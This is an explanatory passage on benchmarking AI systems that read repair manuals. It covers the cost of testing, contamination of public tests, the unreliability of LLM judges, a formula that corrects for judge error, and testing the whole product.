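Running the models would cost fairly little. Ha and colleagues paid $0.0091 per question to have GPT-4.1 answer from five page images. At that price, testing 30,000 fields under four conditions and in two versions would cost about $2,200. The strongest models cost more. In *ParseBench-2*, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.065 a page, about 16 times as much as the cheapest of the ten best systems. Most of the money would go to paying people to check the answer key, trace generated diagrams and take part in the user experiment. A workshop that wants only a rough answer could start with 300 fields and a few dozen altered pages.

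A public test can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then recite the answers. Lai and Huang recommend keeping the old questions for comparison, adding questions about newer events and reporting the two sets separately. Altered pages make the test easier to renew, because a program can choose new values for each release while the pages stay private. They also expose leaks. If last year's altered page listed 31 N·m and this year's lists 34, a model that answers 31 has probably trained on last year's test. The tester must keep altered pages away from real workshops, where someone could mistake them for the manual.

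Many testers use another language model as a judge, but these judges are unreliable in ways that matter for manuals. When both outputs contained an error, the judge that Doulcet and colleagues tested chose the one with the more severe error in 29 percent of comparisons. Model judges also do poorly on images. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, they compared AI image edits with human ones. Their agreement with human raters was only 0.14 to 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the judges tended to choose the AI's edits.

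Exact match can score most fields, but reworded steps and warnings need a judge, and that judge must see the manual page. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty statements it flagged and the share of sound ones it accepted, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it, so the cheapest judge with the source beat the most expensive one without it.

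Testers can also correct for a judge's known errors, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes in a more elaborate form. If people check a sample of the judge's decisions, a simple correction is

true error rate = (share flagged − f) / (t − f),

where t is the share of real errors the judge flags and f is the share of correct answers it flags by mistake. If the judge flags 5 percent of answers, t is 90 percent and f is 2 percent, the true rate is about 3.4 percent. The correction fails when errors are very rare. Among 30,000 answers with three real errors, the same judge would raise about 600 false alarms, and a person would have to check them all.

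For a decision about whether to use a product, only the performance of the whole product matters, because people use a chatbot together with its search program, file converter and hidden instructions. Some products, for example, discard a manual's diagrams before the model receives the file. A tester can upload the altered pages to any product without access to its internals. Testing the four conditions separately is still worthwhile because it shows what to fix. If the search finds the right page 93 percent of the time and the model then reads 99 percent of values correctly, the product gets about 92 percent right, and a better model would hardly help. The provider can change any part of the product without notice, so a workshop should keep a small private set of altered pages and rerun the test after every update.
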